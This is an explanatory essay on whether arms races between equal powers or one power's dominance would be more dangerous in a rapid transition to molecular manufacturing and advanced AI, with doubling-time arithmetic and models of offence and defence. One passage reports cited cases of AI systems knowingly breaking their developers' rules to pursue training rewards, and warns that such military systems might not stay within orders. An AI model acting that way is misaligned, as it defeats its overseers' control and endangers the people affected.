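# Arms races in a rapid transition to molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence: is rivalry between equals safer than one power's dominance?

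## What do symmetric and lopsided rivalry mean in an abrupt technological transition?

If developed, molecular manufacturing and advanced machine intelligence might let a state multiply its military strength within months, days or even hours. Since the 1980s a few engineers, physicists and philosophers have asked how rival states would behave during such a change, and whether a race between roughly equal powers would be more dangerous than the emergence of one power far ahead of the rest.

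Suppose two states both learn that self-replicating factories, or machines able to do the work of engineers and officers, are about five years off. If both get there within the same few weeks, the rivalry is symmetric. Each can then produce weapons faster than any present-day economy could, and each knows that the other can too. If one gets there two years early, the rivalry is lopsided. During those years it alone has the new technology, while the other wonders whether it is safe to wait.

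A *symmetric rivalry* is competition between powers whose technology and resources are roughly equal. In a *lopsided rivalry*, one power is far ahead of all others, and a *laggard* is a competitor that is behind. A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough to disarm or dominate every rival with acceptable losses, and a *dominant power* is the state or group that holds it. A state can be far ahead without being dominant. For example, a two-year lead in factories may give little advantage over a laggard with a thousand nuclear missiles, at least until the factories produce something that stops the missiles.

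### Assemblers and artificial general intelligence

Molecular manufacturing, proposed by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, is a way of making products with machines called *assemblers*, which would place molecules exactly and could also make copies of themselves. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler described assemblers as devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Chemists today mix reactants and let random motion bring them together, whereas an assembler would carry a reactive group to a chosen site and hold it there until a bond formed. Drexler's factories would contain a great many assemblers, along with computers to control them and conveyors to move parts, and would join small parts into larger ones to make products of ordinary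 size, including other factories. He expected enormous output because parts a million times smaller can cycle a million times as often, which raises output per kilogram of factory by the same factor.

The transition could be abrupt because a *self-replicating assembler* builds more assemblers, which build more in turn. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, supposed that such a system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, one machine would become about a trillion in ten hours, after forty doublings, if raw material and energy held out. He expected early systems to be slower and to need special vats and feedstocks, so the ten-hour figure applies to a mature technology.

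The same paper contains an early definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Gubrud meant AI systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military task, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can do these tasks. The owner of such a system can copy it as fast as factories turn out hardware, without educating each copy for twenty years. Such systems could also do the work of AI engineers. If they design better successors, which design better ones again, AI capability might rise very quickly, which writers on the subject call an *intelligence explosion*.

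The two technologies appear together in this literature because each could speed up the other. Gubrud expected molecular machinery to be more complicated than any earlier electromechanical system, so he thought human-level AI would greatly shorten the design work. Assemblers could in turn build computers with vast numbers of components and raise AI well above the human level. In his worst case, both technologies would arrive at once, or assemblers would arrive when people already knew how to build AGI, because deployment would then follow the laboratory breakthrough too fast for anyone to control. He saw a better chance of control if assemblers came early.

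Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel prefer the opposite order, with AI first, partly because assemblers would make computing faster and so leave people less time to train a self-improving AI to behave well. Both camps fear the second technology arriving in a world that already has plenty of the first. For rival states, this means that a lead of a given length gives a larger advantage. A three-month lead, which mattered little to a navy building battleships, could matter a great deal to a state whose factories double in a day.

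### Two kinds of stability

Gubrud borrowed the two main terms that Cold War strategists used to analyse rivalry. *Arms-race stability* means that surging ahead in a build-up brings no significant gain, because the rival will match the effort or because the balance of power hardly depends on who is slightly ahead. In the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each add thousands of warheads without coming nearer to a victory worth having. *Crisis stability* means that striking or mobilising first brings no significant gain. The first intercontinental missiles weakened it around 1960, because planners had to assume that an attack might destroy their bombers and missiles on the ground with only minutes of warning, so the side that waited might have nothing left to fire.

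Rivals can have either kind of stability without the other. Two states may have no reason to build more weapons and still own weapons that give an advantage to whoever shoots first. A *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate, restored some calm in the nuclear case. The standard example is missile submarines, which an attacker could not find in the open ocean.

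A first strike can be preemptive or preventive. A state makes a *preemptive attack* when it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Throughout the 1950s, the United States kept its forces ready to launch a massive one if a major war looked inevitable. A state makes a *preventive attack* when it expects the enemy to be stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any nuclear weapons. Preemption is the classic worry when two equal rivals are ready to strike at short notice, and prevention is the classic worry when one state is falling behind the other.

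### Equal in what?

"Roughly equal" can refer to technology, arsenals or resources, and arguments about arms races often switch between these meanings. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, both superpowers had the basic technology, but the Americans had many more bombs. A state's arsenal can also be much smaller than the one it could build. Gubrud estimated that China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with conventional technology, and neither had tried. Iraq in 1991 was weaker than the United States in technology, arsenal and resources, which is why he argued that the easy American victory was no guide to a war between peers.

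With ordinary industry, arsenals change slowly, so a count of weapons is a fair guide to military strength over the next few years. With self-replicating production it would not be, because a state with a small army and working assemblers could overtake a state with a large army and no assemblers within days. Gubrud therefore ranked a country's position in the technology race first and its natural resources second, and he thought most countries had enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. On this view, it hardly matters whether conventional arsenals are equal on the day the technology arrives. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since they might hold off a leader whose factories have not yet reached full production.

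Rivals are also unlikely to have exactly equal technology, or to stay equal if they do. One side's machines will copy themselves a little faster, and exponential growth compounds the difference. Suppose one state's assemblers double every fifteen minutes and the other's every sixteen. After eight hours the faster side has gone through 32 doublings and the slower side 30, so a gap of about 7 per cent in speed has become a four-to-one gap in output. A symmetric rivalry could therefore become lopsided within hours. Limits on material and energy would eventually close some of that gap, if the slower side still had time to catch up.

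### How the question developed

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) listed replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as basic threats to life on Earth. His main military worry was lopsided rivalry, in which one state makes a sudden breakthrough. He saw this as a reason to compete, and in the letters that Rudy Baum introduced, he wrote that leaving molecular manufacturing undeveloped would amount to unilateral disarmament. Gubrud focused instead on rivalry between equals. He thought several powers would probably acquire the technology at about the same time, and argued that self-replicating factories would make a confrontation between them unstable.

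In the 2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American non-profit led by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, warned that two competing nations might enter an unstable arms race, according to a report summarised in KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). Treder and Phoenix also expected the first country with a working factory to gain immense power, according to *Molecular Manufacturing: Social and Ethical Considerations*, an essay on a Dartmouth College website. An economic shock could make matters worse. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* used the example of China, whose economy then relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment that might disappear once other countries could make everything at home. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* treats how long the technology would take to reach the stage of exponential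 spread as the major unknown, and much of the disagreement about how dangerous a race would be stems from this uncertainty.

Since about 2009 the discussion has moved to AI. Carl Shulman, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and others asked how competing developers would behave if the first to build a very capable AI might win everything. Competition between American and Chinese developers has since made this a current policy question. Not everyone accepts that a race has to happen. Umbrello and Baum point out that of roughly 200 countries only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. This is a good argument that races aren't inevitable, but it is less reassuring about their danger, because those two countries produced tens of thousands of warheads.

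### Can anyone build an assembler?

Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system, and chemists dispute whether anyone can. Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and there is no room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom might stick to the finger that picked it up. Drexler replied, in the letters in Rudy Baum's article, that his designs had no such fingers. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours without help, and enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) already join molecules precisely.

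Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works only in water can make a silicon crystal, steel, or most of what modern industry needs. Drexler said his factories would be dry and mechanical, that positioning would keep the wrong molecules apart, and that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley eventually granted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but wrote that it would usually be the wrong one and that very few reactions would work reliably.

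Umbrello and Baum concede that the technology may never be feasible, but they offer the ribosome as a proof of principle. This example does little to answer Smalley, who accepted that ribosomes work but denied that they could work outside water. Settling the dispute needed experiments, but GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) noted that universities gave the subject little explicit attention. The most relevant recent work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and is partly funded by the Canadian government.

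Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon atoms on silicon with an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. It moves a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules, where the usual instrument moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. Each molecule both images the chip and acts as a tool that reacts with it. The tools carried two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The team prepared a reactive site on the chip, removed the iodine with a voltage, lined the tool up with the site, switched the voltage off and brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon stayed on the silicon. They worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts, and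 success rates for the four kinds of step ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. The team arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X and built chains four carbons long.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), measures the problem in Smalley's last complaint. The researchers tried the same tool on bare, unprepared silicon, and it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. Drexler had said that a chemist who gets the wrong product should change the conditions, and that approach worked here.

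*Mechanosynthesis*, published by Biostasis, a cryonics website with high hopes for the technology, sees substantial support for Drexler in these results. That seems right on the narrow point that mechanical positioning can form chosen bonds in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. But the list of reactions is still very short, and each tool delivers its carbon only once. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, a run of 100 steps has about one chance in 1,400 of finishing without a mistake, and a useful machine would need vastly more than 100. The microscope does let researchers see a fault and sometimes repair it. Biostasis also lists independent replication as an open question, which matters because Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have argued for such machines for decades, co-wrote both papers.

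Forecasts of when molecular manufacturing will arrive deserve little weight. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (Kurzweil Library, 2003), Phoenix had "very little doubt" that it would come within three decades and thought ten years possible. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (80,000 Hours) cites the researcher Ben Snodin's guess of a 4 to 5 per cent chance by 2040, an estimate he called unstable, and adds that automated science could bring the technology sooner.

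AI is much further along. Commercial systems already write software and do parts of scientific research, and are improving fast, though people disagree about how close they are to meeting Gubrud's test of replacing a human in essentially any task. AI has also begun to help place molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September on such a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It learned by trial and reward how to push carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface and arranged 37 of them in a honeycomb, according to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*. The job took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours. At the speed Drexler predicted, 900 operations would take about a thousandth of a second. A human operator also still has to restore the microscope's tip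 from time to time.

If Smalley is right that molecular assemblers are impossible, most of the strategic problem remains. Gubrud observed that any fully automated production system can in principle reproduce itself, whether or not it works molecule by molecule. Mines, power stations and factories run by AGI without people could build more of their kind. They would double far more slowly than assemblers, so a rival would have longer to notice.

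## Why might an arms race between equals be unstable?

During the Cold War, each superpower had years to answer the other's build-up. Gubrud thought that self-replicating factories would take that time away, even from two states with the same technology and resources. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that the factories would multiply until rival forces were packed so closely together that whoever fired first would gain. His argument begins with simple arithmetic but later relies on guesses about weapons that don't exist.

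### Why nobody could afford to start late

Gubrud imagined production in stages. Self-replicating assemblers would first copy themselves until they ran short of material or energy, which might take only a few hours if any special facilities they needed were already in place. They would then build weapon-making machines, which would produce the finished weapons. Each later stage might take minutes to hours. In as little as a day, a state could go from a small plant to the largest arsenal that its supplies of energy and common light elements, such as carbon, would allow.

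During the copying stage, a side that starts one generation late has half as many machines as its rival, and one that starts two generations late has a quarter as many. The gap carries over to the weapons, so Gubrud equated each lost generation with a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. He thought even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a preemptive attack to succeed.

Matching the other side's effort kept the later Cold War fairly steady, but in a rapid transition it works only if both sides start at almost the same time. Even if two governments would both prefer not to build anything, each has to consider that the other might start and that it might not find out until a day later. Each can guard against this by getting everything ready to build, but the other side will find those preparations hard to distinguish from a start.

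Cost would not hold them back either. With ordinary industry, an army competes with schools and roads for workers and steel, whereas a state with assemblers could multiply its forces very cheaply. Gubrud therefore doubted that any state would long keep its arsenal hundreds or thousands of times smaller than it could easily be. He expected a state to begin cautiously, others to notice and make similar increases, and arsenals then to double repeatedly.

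### How much is a head start worth?

If both sides' factories double every T hours and one side starts h hours early, its forces outnumber the other's by 2^(h/T) to 1 until it runs out of material or energy. With fifteen-minute doubling, a one-hour head start allows four extra doublings, a ratio of 16 to 1. With daily doubling, the same hour gives a negligible advantage of about 1.03 to 1, but a week's head start gives 128 to 1. The danger therefore depends on how fast the factories copy themselves, not just on whether they can.

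In the table below, "ceiling" means that the leader would run out of resources before the laggard had even started.

| Doubling time | One-hour head start | One-week head start | One-year head start | Head start that gives 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | ceiling | ceiling | 24 minutes |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 128 to 1 | ceiling | 38 hours |
| 1 week | 1.004 to 1 | 2 to 1 | ceiling | 11 days |
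| 1 year | about equal | 1.01 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 19 months |
| 15 years | about equal | about equal | 1.05 to 1 | 24 years |

The last column shows how long a government has to find out, decide and begin if it wants to avoid being outnumbered three to one. At Gubrud's speed it has 24 minutes, less than the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If factories double once a year, it has 19 months.

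The fifteen-minute figure is Gubrud's guess for mature assemblers. Mike Treder's essay for IEET described portable appliances that make their own weight in products every day, which implies a doubling time of about a day if they make more appliances. Neither figure comes from a working machine. Estimates for more familiar kinds of robot factories are slower. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time of today's economy at about fifteen years.

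The best-documented estimate is that output could double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates this from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and from tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns. It uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand while supplying all its own inputs, which here include the robots and computer chips that would replace workers.

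Growth would be so much faster than today's because the economy could reinvest more of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no one to staff them. An economy that can build its own workers doesn't have this limit. Binder found that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

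The calculation assumes that AI can already do all the work. It also assumes the production methods of 2017, which suit human workers, so Binder thinks the true rate is probably higher. But an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Growth would be even slower at first, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years to double again.

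The objection that early systems would be slow therefore looks right for any factory that engineers can now describe in detail. It contradicts Gubrud's premise that a generation lasts minutes, and he accepted that early assemblers would be slow. It also weakens his conclusion a good deal, because when factories double once a year, a month's delay leaves one side only about 6 per cent behind the other, and governments have coped with larger gaps.

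A small gap between rivals could matter much more in the later stages of industrial growth. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: human workers directed by AI, then machines that replicate without human labour, and finally atomically precise manufacturing, another name for molecular manufacturing. Suppose one state's industry starts doubling every week six weeks before its rival's does. When both were doubling once a year, a six-week lead made the leader's industry about 8 per cent larger. After six weeks of weekly doubling, the leader's industry is about 64 times the size of its rival's. Two states that had lived comfortably with a small gap for years could find it overwhelming within six weeks.

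### Would the resource limit restore parity?

No country can double its factories forever, and if two rivals have similar resources, the laggard will eventually build as much as the leader. For example, if factories double every fifteen minutes and resources run out after forty doublings, a leader with a one-hour head start will reach its limit after ten hours, when the laggard has a sixteenth as much. The laggard keeps doubling and draws level an hour later. However fast the factories double, the laggard catches up in a time equal to the original head start.

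The arithmetic supports this objection's claim that a late start does no lasting harm, but the two sides may not stay at peace until the rival catches up. Although a resource limit makes the eventual balance steadier, it also means that the leader's advantage will end at a time the leader can predict. Gubrud pointed out that a state which had begun early and in secret might feel compelled to use its lead before losing it. With a week's head start and daily doubling, the leader would outnumber its rival by more than three to one for over five days after reaching the ceiling, which is long enough for a cabinet to decide on war.

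Equal ceilings are also an assumption. Gubrud expected each side to seek material in places with no settled owner, such as the oceans and space, and whoever got there first might raise its own ceiling at the other's expense. He also expected the competition to continue after resources ran out, because each side could keep rearranging and improving its forces as it learned about its opponent's.

### Contact at sea, in orbit and along borders

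The argument so far concerns arms-race stability. To show that a crisis would also be unstable, Gubrud had to explain why the side that fired first would gain.

Gubrud began with the ocean, where missile submarines hide. He expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a submarine in waters where its owner could not keep the sensors out. Small armed machines from both sides would fill the sea, mingling at every depth. Near-Earth orbit would be just as crowded, with faster weapons, perhaps including beams that travel at the speed of light. Along land borders, each side would face missiles much faster than today's ballistic missiles. Gubrud also considered attackers who tunnel through rock to blow up an enemy from below.

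Forces that mingle like this are vulnerable to surprise attack. The attacker sends a coded order shortly beforehand, and all its machines fire at their nearest enemies at the same instant. The victim can program its machines to fire back when they detect an attack, but the warning travels no faster than light, and processing and relaying it takes extra time. As the build-up continues, the nearest enemy gets closer, so the *strike time*, the time a weapon needs to reach its target, shrinks. In Gubrud's view, this increases the advantage of surprise.

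The sea would have to be very crowded for signal speed to matter. Light takes about 17 milliseconds to cross 5,000 kilometres of ocean, and in that time a projectile moving at a kilometre a second travels 17 metres. An ambush on the surface would therefore be over before a warning could cross the ocean if most craft had an enemy within 17 metres. Filling a square 5,000 kilometres wide that densely would take roughly 90 billion craft. No navy has ever come near that number, but molecular manufacturing that doubled the fleet every fifteen minutes could reach it from a single craft in about 37 doublings, or a little over nine hours. Robot factories that doubled it yearly would need many years, even if they started with millions of drones, so this scenario has little to do with them.

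Along borders, by contrast, the most valuable targets lie some way behind the front, so Gubrud did not expect strike times to fall towards zero as the build-up continued, though they would still be very short. A state with such missiles along its frontier would risk enormous damage in the first minutes of a war unless it attacked first, even if there were not billions of them.

An arms race between two exactly equal sides would already be unstable, and inequality would make it more so. Gubrud thought that a state which knew it was slightly inferior would have a reason to begin its build-up early and in secret. A superpower that saw a newcomer gaining quickly would have a reason to attack before the newcomer caught up. Since both would keep secrets, each might also wrongly fear that it was weaker.

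Rivals may go to war because they misjudge their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could assess the same balance of power, reach different conclusions and go to war, each expecting a good chance of victory. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that enemy hackers were already inside its systems.

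### Artificial intelligence without assemblers

Gubrud thought AI alone might lead to much the same instability, even if assemblers proved unworkable. He argued that people, more than materials or technology, had set the pace of the Cold War arms race. Even engineers who believed the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and went home at night. People also resisted senseless wars and the burden of futile arms races. If AGI took over their work, a government could order its whole military and industrial system into action "without delay or resistance", as *Nanotechnology and International Security* puts it.

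Binder reaches a similar view on economic grounds. An automated economy would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so a small country with such an economy could field far more firepower than a much more populous country without one. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At today's growth rate, it means only about 10 per cent more.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the feedback behind an intelligence explosion as a particular threat to the balance between states, because those that fell behind might find it practically impossible to catch up while growth continued. If this is right, states would fear starting late on research long before anyone had built an automated arms factory. They would also find it harder to monitor each other's progress, because a better program can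 run on existing computers.

The claim about obedience looks weaker now than it did in 1997. Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke their developers' rules to pursue the rewards used in their training. A military run by such systems would lack the restraint that tired or unwilling people provide, and its commanders could not be sure it would stay within its orders. This adds another way for shooting to start in a tense confrontation without either government choosing it.

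Speed could lead governments to hand more decisions to machines, including nuclear ones. The same three writers expect a race to leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and they think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes has a reason to let a machine fire them, but the machine may fire in response to a false alarm that a cautious officer would have questioned.

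### Arsenals that nobody can count

Treder's essay for IEET added political reasons to Gubrud's military ones. Nuclear weapons require massive research and industrial development, which other countries can track fairly easily. A molecular manufacturing programme would be harder to track. Engineers could make and test prototypes cheaply, improve the design quickly, and then produce vast numbers of the finished weapon overnight. A neighbour would need to know what the country could have next week, and even a perfect count of today's weapons would be little help.

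Suppose an intelligence service gets a perfect count of its rival's arms factories once a month. If the number of factories doubles every year, it will grow by about 6 per cent before the next count. If it doubles every day, it could grow a billionfold in that time, though more realistically the rival would reach its limit first. Treder accepted that such uncertainty could make governments cautious, but he thought it could also tempt them to strike first. Uncertainty about a rival's strength discourages a state from attacking if it fears retaliation but encourages it to attack if it fears falling behind, and very fast doubling would give it good reason to fear both.

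Treder also expected many more countries to have molecular manufacturing than now have nuclear weapons, unless someone contained its spread. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs of rivals, while thirty states would form 435. Most of those pairs would never come near a war. But a state that arms to match its strongest rival also frightens its weaker neighbours, so a quarrel between two countries could lead several others to arm. Treder feared that regional conflicts would get out of control in this way, and that rival groups inside countries would use the technology for coups and civil wars.

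His last point was that countries able to make everything at home would trade less and therefore have less reason to stay on good terms with one another. Gubrud made the same point and added that trade would decline just as the oceans, Antarctica and space became worth claiming. He thought disputes over these places could divide even friendly democracies.

Treder's argument about lost trade is the least convincing part of the case. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway, so losing trade may matter less than he supposed. Rendall and colleagues also mention that very fast growth might reduce the risk of war by largely removing scarcity as a source of conflict. A country that can make what it needs from local materials has less reason to conquer a neighbour for its mines or oilfields. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

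### Would growing forces favour attack or defence?

Gubrud's argument assumes that attacking is worthwhile. The relative ease of attacking and defending is called the *offence-defence balance*. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attack is easier than defence, states feel more threatened by one another and are more inclined to attack while they can. If defence were much easier, two heavily armed neighbours might live in peace even if one had several times as many weapons.

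*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both sides' forces grow, as they do in Gubrud's race. In its model of an invasion, the attacker has to break through a defended front. One version has ten points along the front, and no more than one unit of troops can usefully fight at any of them. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops.

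When both sides grow equally, the advantage goes first to the attacker and later to the defender. With one unit on each side, the attacker meets only a tenth of a unit at its chosen point, and 0.8 units get through after losses. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through, and with four each, 0.8 do. With five or more each, none get through, because the defender has at least half a unit at every point and the attacker has no room to bring up enough troops to beat it.

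Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in cyberattacks that use software flaws unknown to the defender. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. On average, the attacker will have 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Better automated tools could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that the tools find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

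In the invasion model, a defender with five units can stop an attacker with any number, even sixteen times as many. This contradicts Gubrud's premise that each generation a state falls behind brings a matching military disadvantage. Once a state has enough forces to fill its front, it can fall behind without much danger, so it has little reason to race. But the model covers only a single round of fighting between forces of equal quality. An attacker with a large surplus could attack in repeated waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe had not explored that case in depth, though they suspected the basic pattern would hold.

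Missile defence probably works differently. If 100 missiles each face one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, about 20 get through. With 10,000 missiles and 10,000 interceptors, about 2,000 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that defenders could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way, so they expected larger numbers to keep favouring the attacker. They were less certain about drone swarms. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually saturate the airspace around a target.

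A further reason their work doesn't refute Gubrud is that Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately set aside the advantage of moving first, which Jervis had treated as a separate part of the subject. Gubrud's fleets at sea and in orbit have no front line to fill and are vulnerable to surprise attack. Two states could share a land border that no army can cross and still have fleets that would not survive an ambush. The defensive advantage in the model makes an arms race on land look much less urgent, but a crisis at sea or in space could remain as unstable as Gubrud feared.

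Recent experience doesn't show whether new technology will favour attack or defence, a question *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls "genuinely unsettled". In Ukraine, cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have inflicted ruinous losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles, which arguably favours defence. But Gubrud expected dense, cheap sensors to expose submarines too, so the same technology might protect a front line and endanger a nuclear deterrent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that AI built for defence may shift the balance in unpredictable ways, since a tool for finding software flaws can help both to repair and to exploit them.

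Even a clear shift towards attack need not be bad in every respect. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces can keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a middling advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war between them is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. Gubrud's race, with enormous arsenals on both sides, looks most like the middling case.

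### Would nuclear retaliation still deter?

One objection is that striking first would bring no gain worth having, because a state could destroy every enemy machine in the ocean within a second and still lose its cities to nuclear weapons an hour later. Gubrud largely accepted this. He limited his military argument to a world without a "balance of terror" and wrote that large numbers of nuclear weapons ought to deter any adventure likely to provoke their use. He also expected the new factories to make more of these weapons, so that a race might end with hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads.

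Gubrud's remaining doubt was about how people would reason. A commander might expect fighting to stay in the ocean and in orbit, with each side sparing the other's cities to protect its own. If both sides thought this way, nuclear weapons would make a limited war seem safer to start. Gubrud thought a confrontation so large and intense was more likely to lead to war without anyone planning it. His only evidence for this was the crises of the Cold War, when both sides had far more time to think.

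Experts also disagree about whether advanced AI could find or disarm the weapons kept for retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, even by AI far more capable than any human. But they add that fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. A government that believes its submarines are visible has a reason to use them early, whether or not it is right.

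## Could one power gain a decisive lead?

A state far enough ahead could escape the confrontation between equals by disarming its rivals before they caught up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this position a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay on economic dominance, quotes his definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 fell far short of that. To do better, a leader would have to turn its technology into usable strength before anyone else had the same technology, and that strength would have to work against countries with nuclear missiles.

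### Weapons designed before anyone can build them

A new technology usually takes years to yield good weapons. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but purpose-built fighter aircraft appeared only during the First World War, when every major power already had aeroplanes. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could break this pattern, because engineers could do much of the design work before the first assembler existed, which he called *design-ahead*. Physicists understand the forces between atoms well enough to simulate a molecular bearing or motor on a computer. A design team could check that the parts fit and hold together, then store the plans until an assembler could build them.

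Suppose one state builds an assembler a year before its rival, and good weapons take five years to design. If the leader starts designing weapons only once its assembler works, the rival will have had an assembler for four years by the time the first weapon is ready, and the head start will have gained the leader very little. If the designs are already finished, the leader needs only a few weeks for its machines to multiply and make the weapons. It then has about eleven months in which nobody else has anything similar.

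The designs would probably not work the first time. Programmers control every instruction in a computer and still spend much of their time finding faults, and the designers of a machine that nobody has built would have less to go on. Blue and colleagues met a small-scale version of this problem when their carbon-placing tool often failed on bare silicon. Testing a weapon with vast numbers of molecular parts could take much of the eleven months.

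The rival can design ahead too, since simulation needs no assembler. It would then have its own weapon designs ready and could start production within weeks of getting an assembler. Design-ahead therefore makes a short lead more useful, but it also means the lead could end abruptly.

### How four months could become 33 years

In an outline of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI could widen a lead by speeding up research. They did not expect AI in existing kinds of weapon, such as drones, to upset the balance between major powers, because a country that is slightly behind can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They were more concerned about a state that had advanced AI to itself for a few months and used it to design better AI. In those months it might get many generations of technology ahead of its rivals. They thought a lead that large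 was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let a state safely disarm a nuclear power.

The gap between two powers, measured in research time at the old pace, is the laggard's delay multiplied by the leader's speedup. If the laggard is four months behind and the leader's research runs at ten times the old pace, the gap is 40 months, or about 3.3 years. If the leader's research runs at 100 times the old pace, the gap is 400 months, or about 33 years.

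Those figures apply when the laggard reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. The table shows how far behind the laggard would be one year after the leader began to accelerate, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| What the laggard does | Leader at 10 times the old pace | Leader at 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on at the old pace | 9.3 years | 99 years |
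| Begins the same acceleration four months after the leader | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| Copies each advance after six weeks | 1.2 years | 11.5 years |
| Copies each advance after one week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |

Once the laggard accelerates to the same speed, the gap stops growing, and the laggard will have in four months whatever the leader has today. But if the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. Suppose the leader moves from ten times the old pace to 100 times after its first four months, and the laggard follows the same path four months later. When the laggard finishes its four months at ten times the old pace, it is behind by 33 years of progress at the old pace. If instead useful discoveries run out after ten years' worth of progress, a leader working at ten times the old pace makes them all in a year, and the laggard catches up four months later.

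Copying helps only if the copiers speed up too. If the leader goes from ten to 100 times the old pace, the laggard would have to cut its delay from six weeks to about four days to keep the gap at 1.2 years of progress at the old pace. A spy might steal a file in four days, but engineers would still have to understand it and build something from it.

A four-month delay is a modest assumption by historical standards. Shulman and Armstrong note that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and that two of the followers had help. The Soviet Union had spies in the American project, and British scientists had worked on it.

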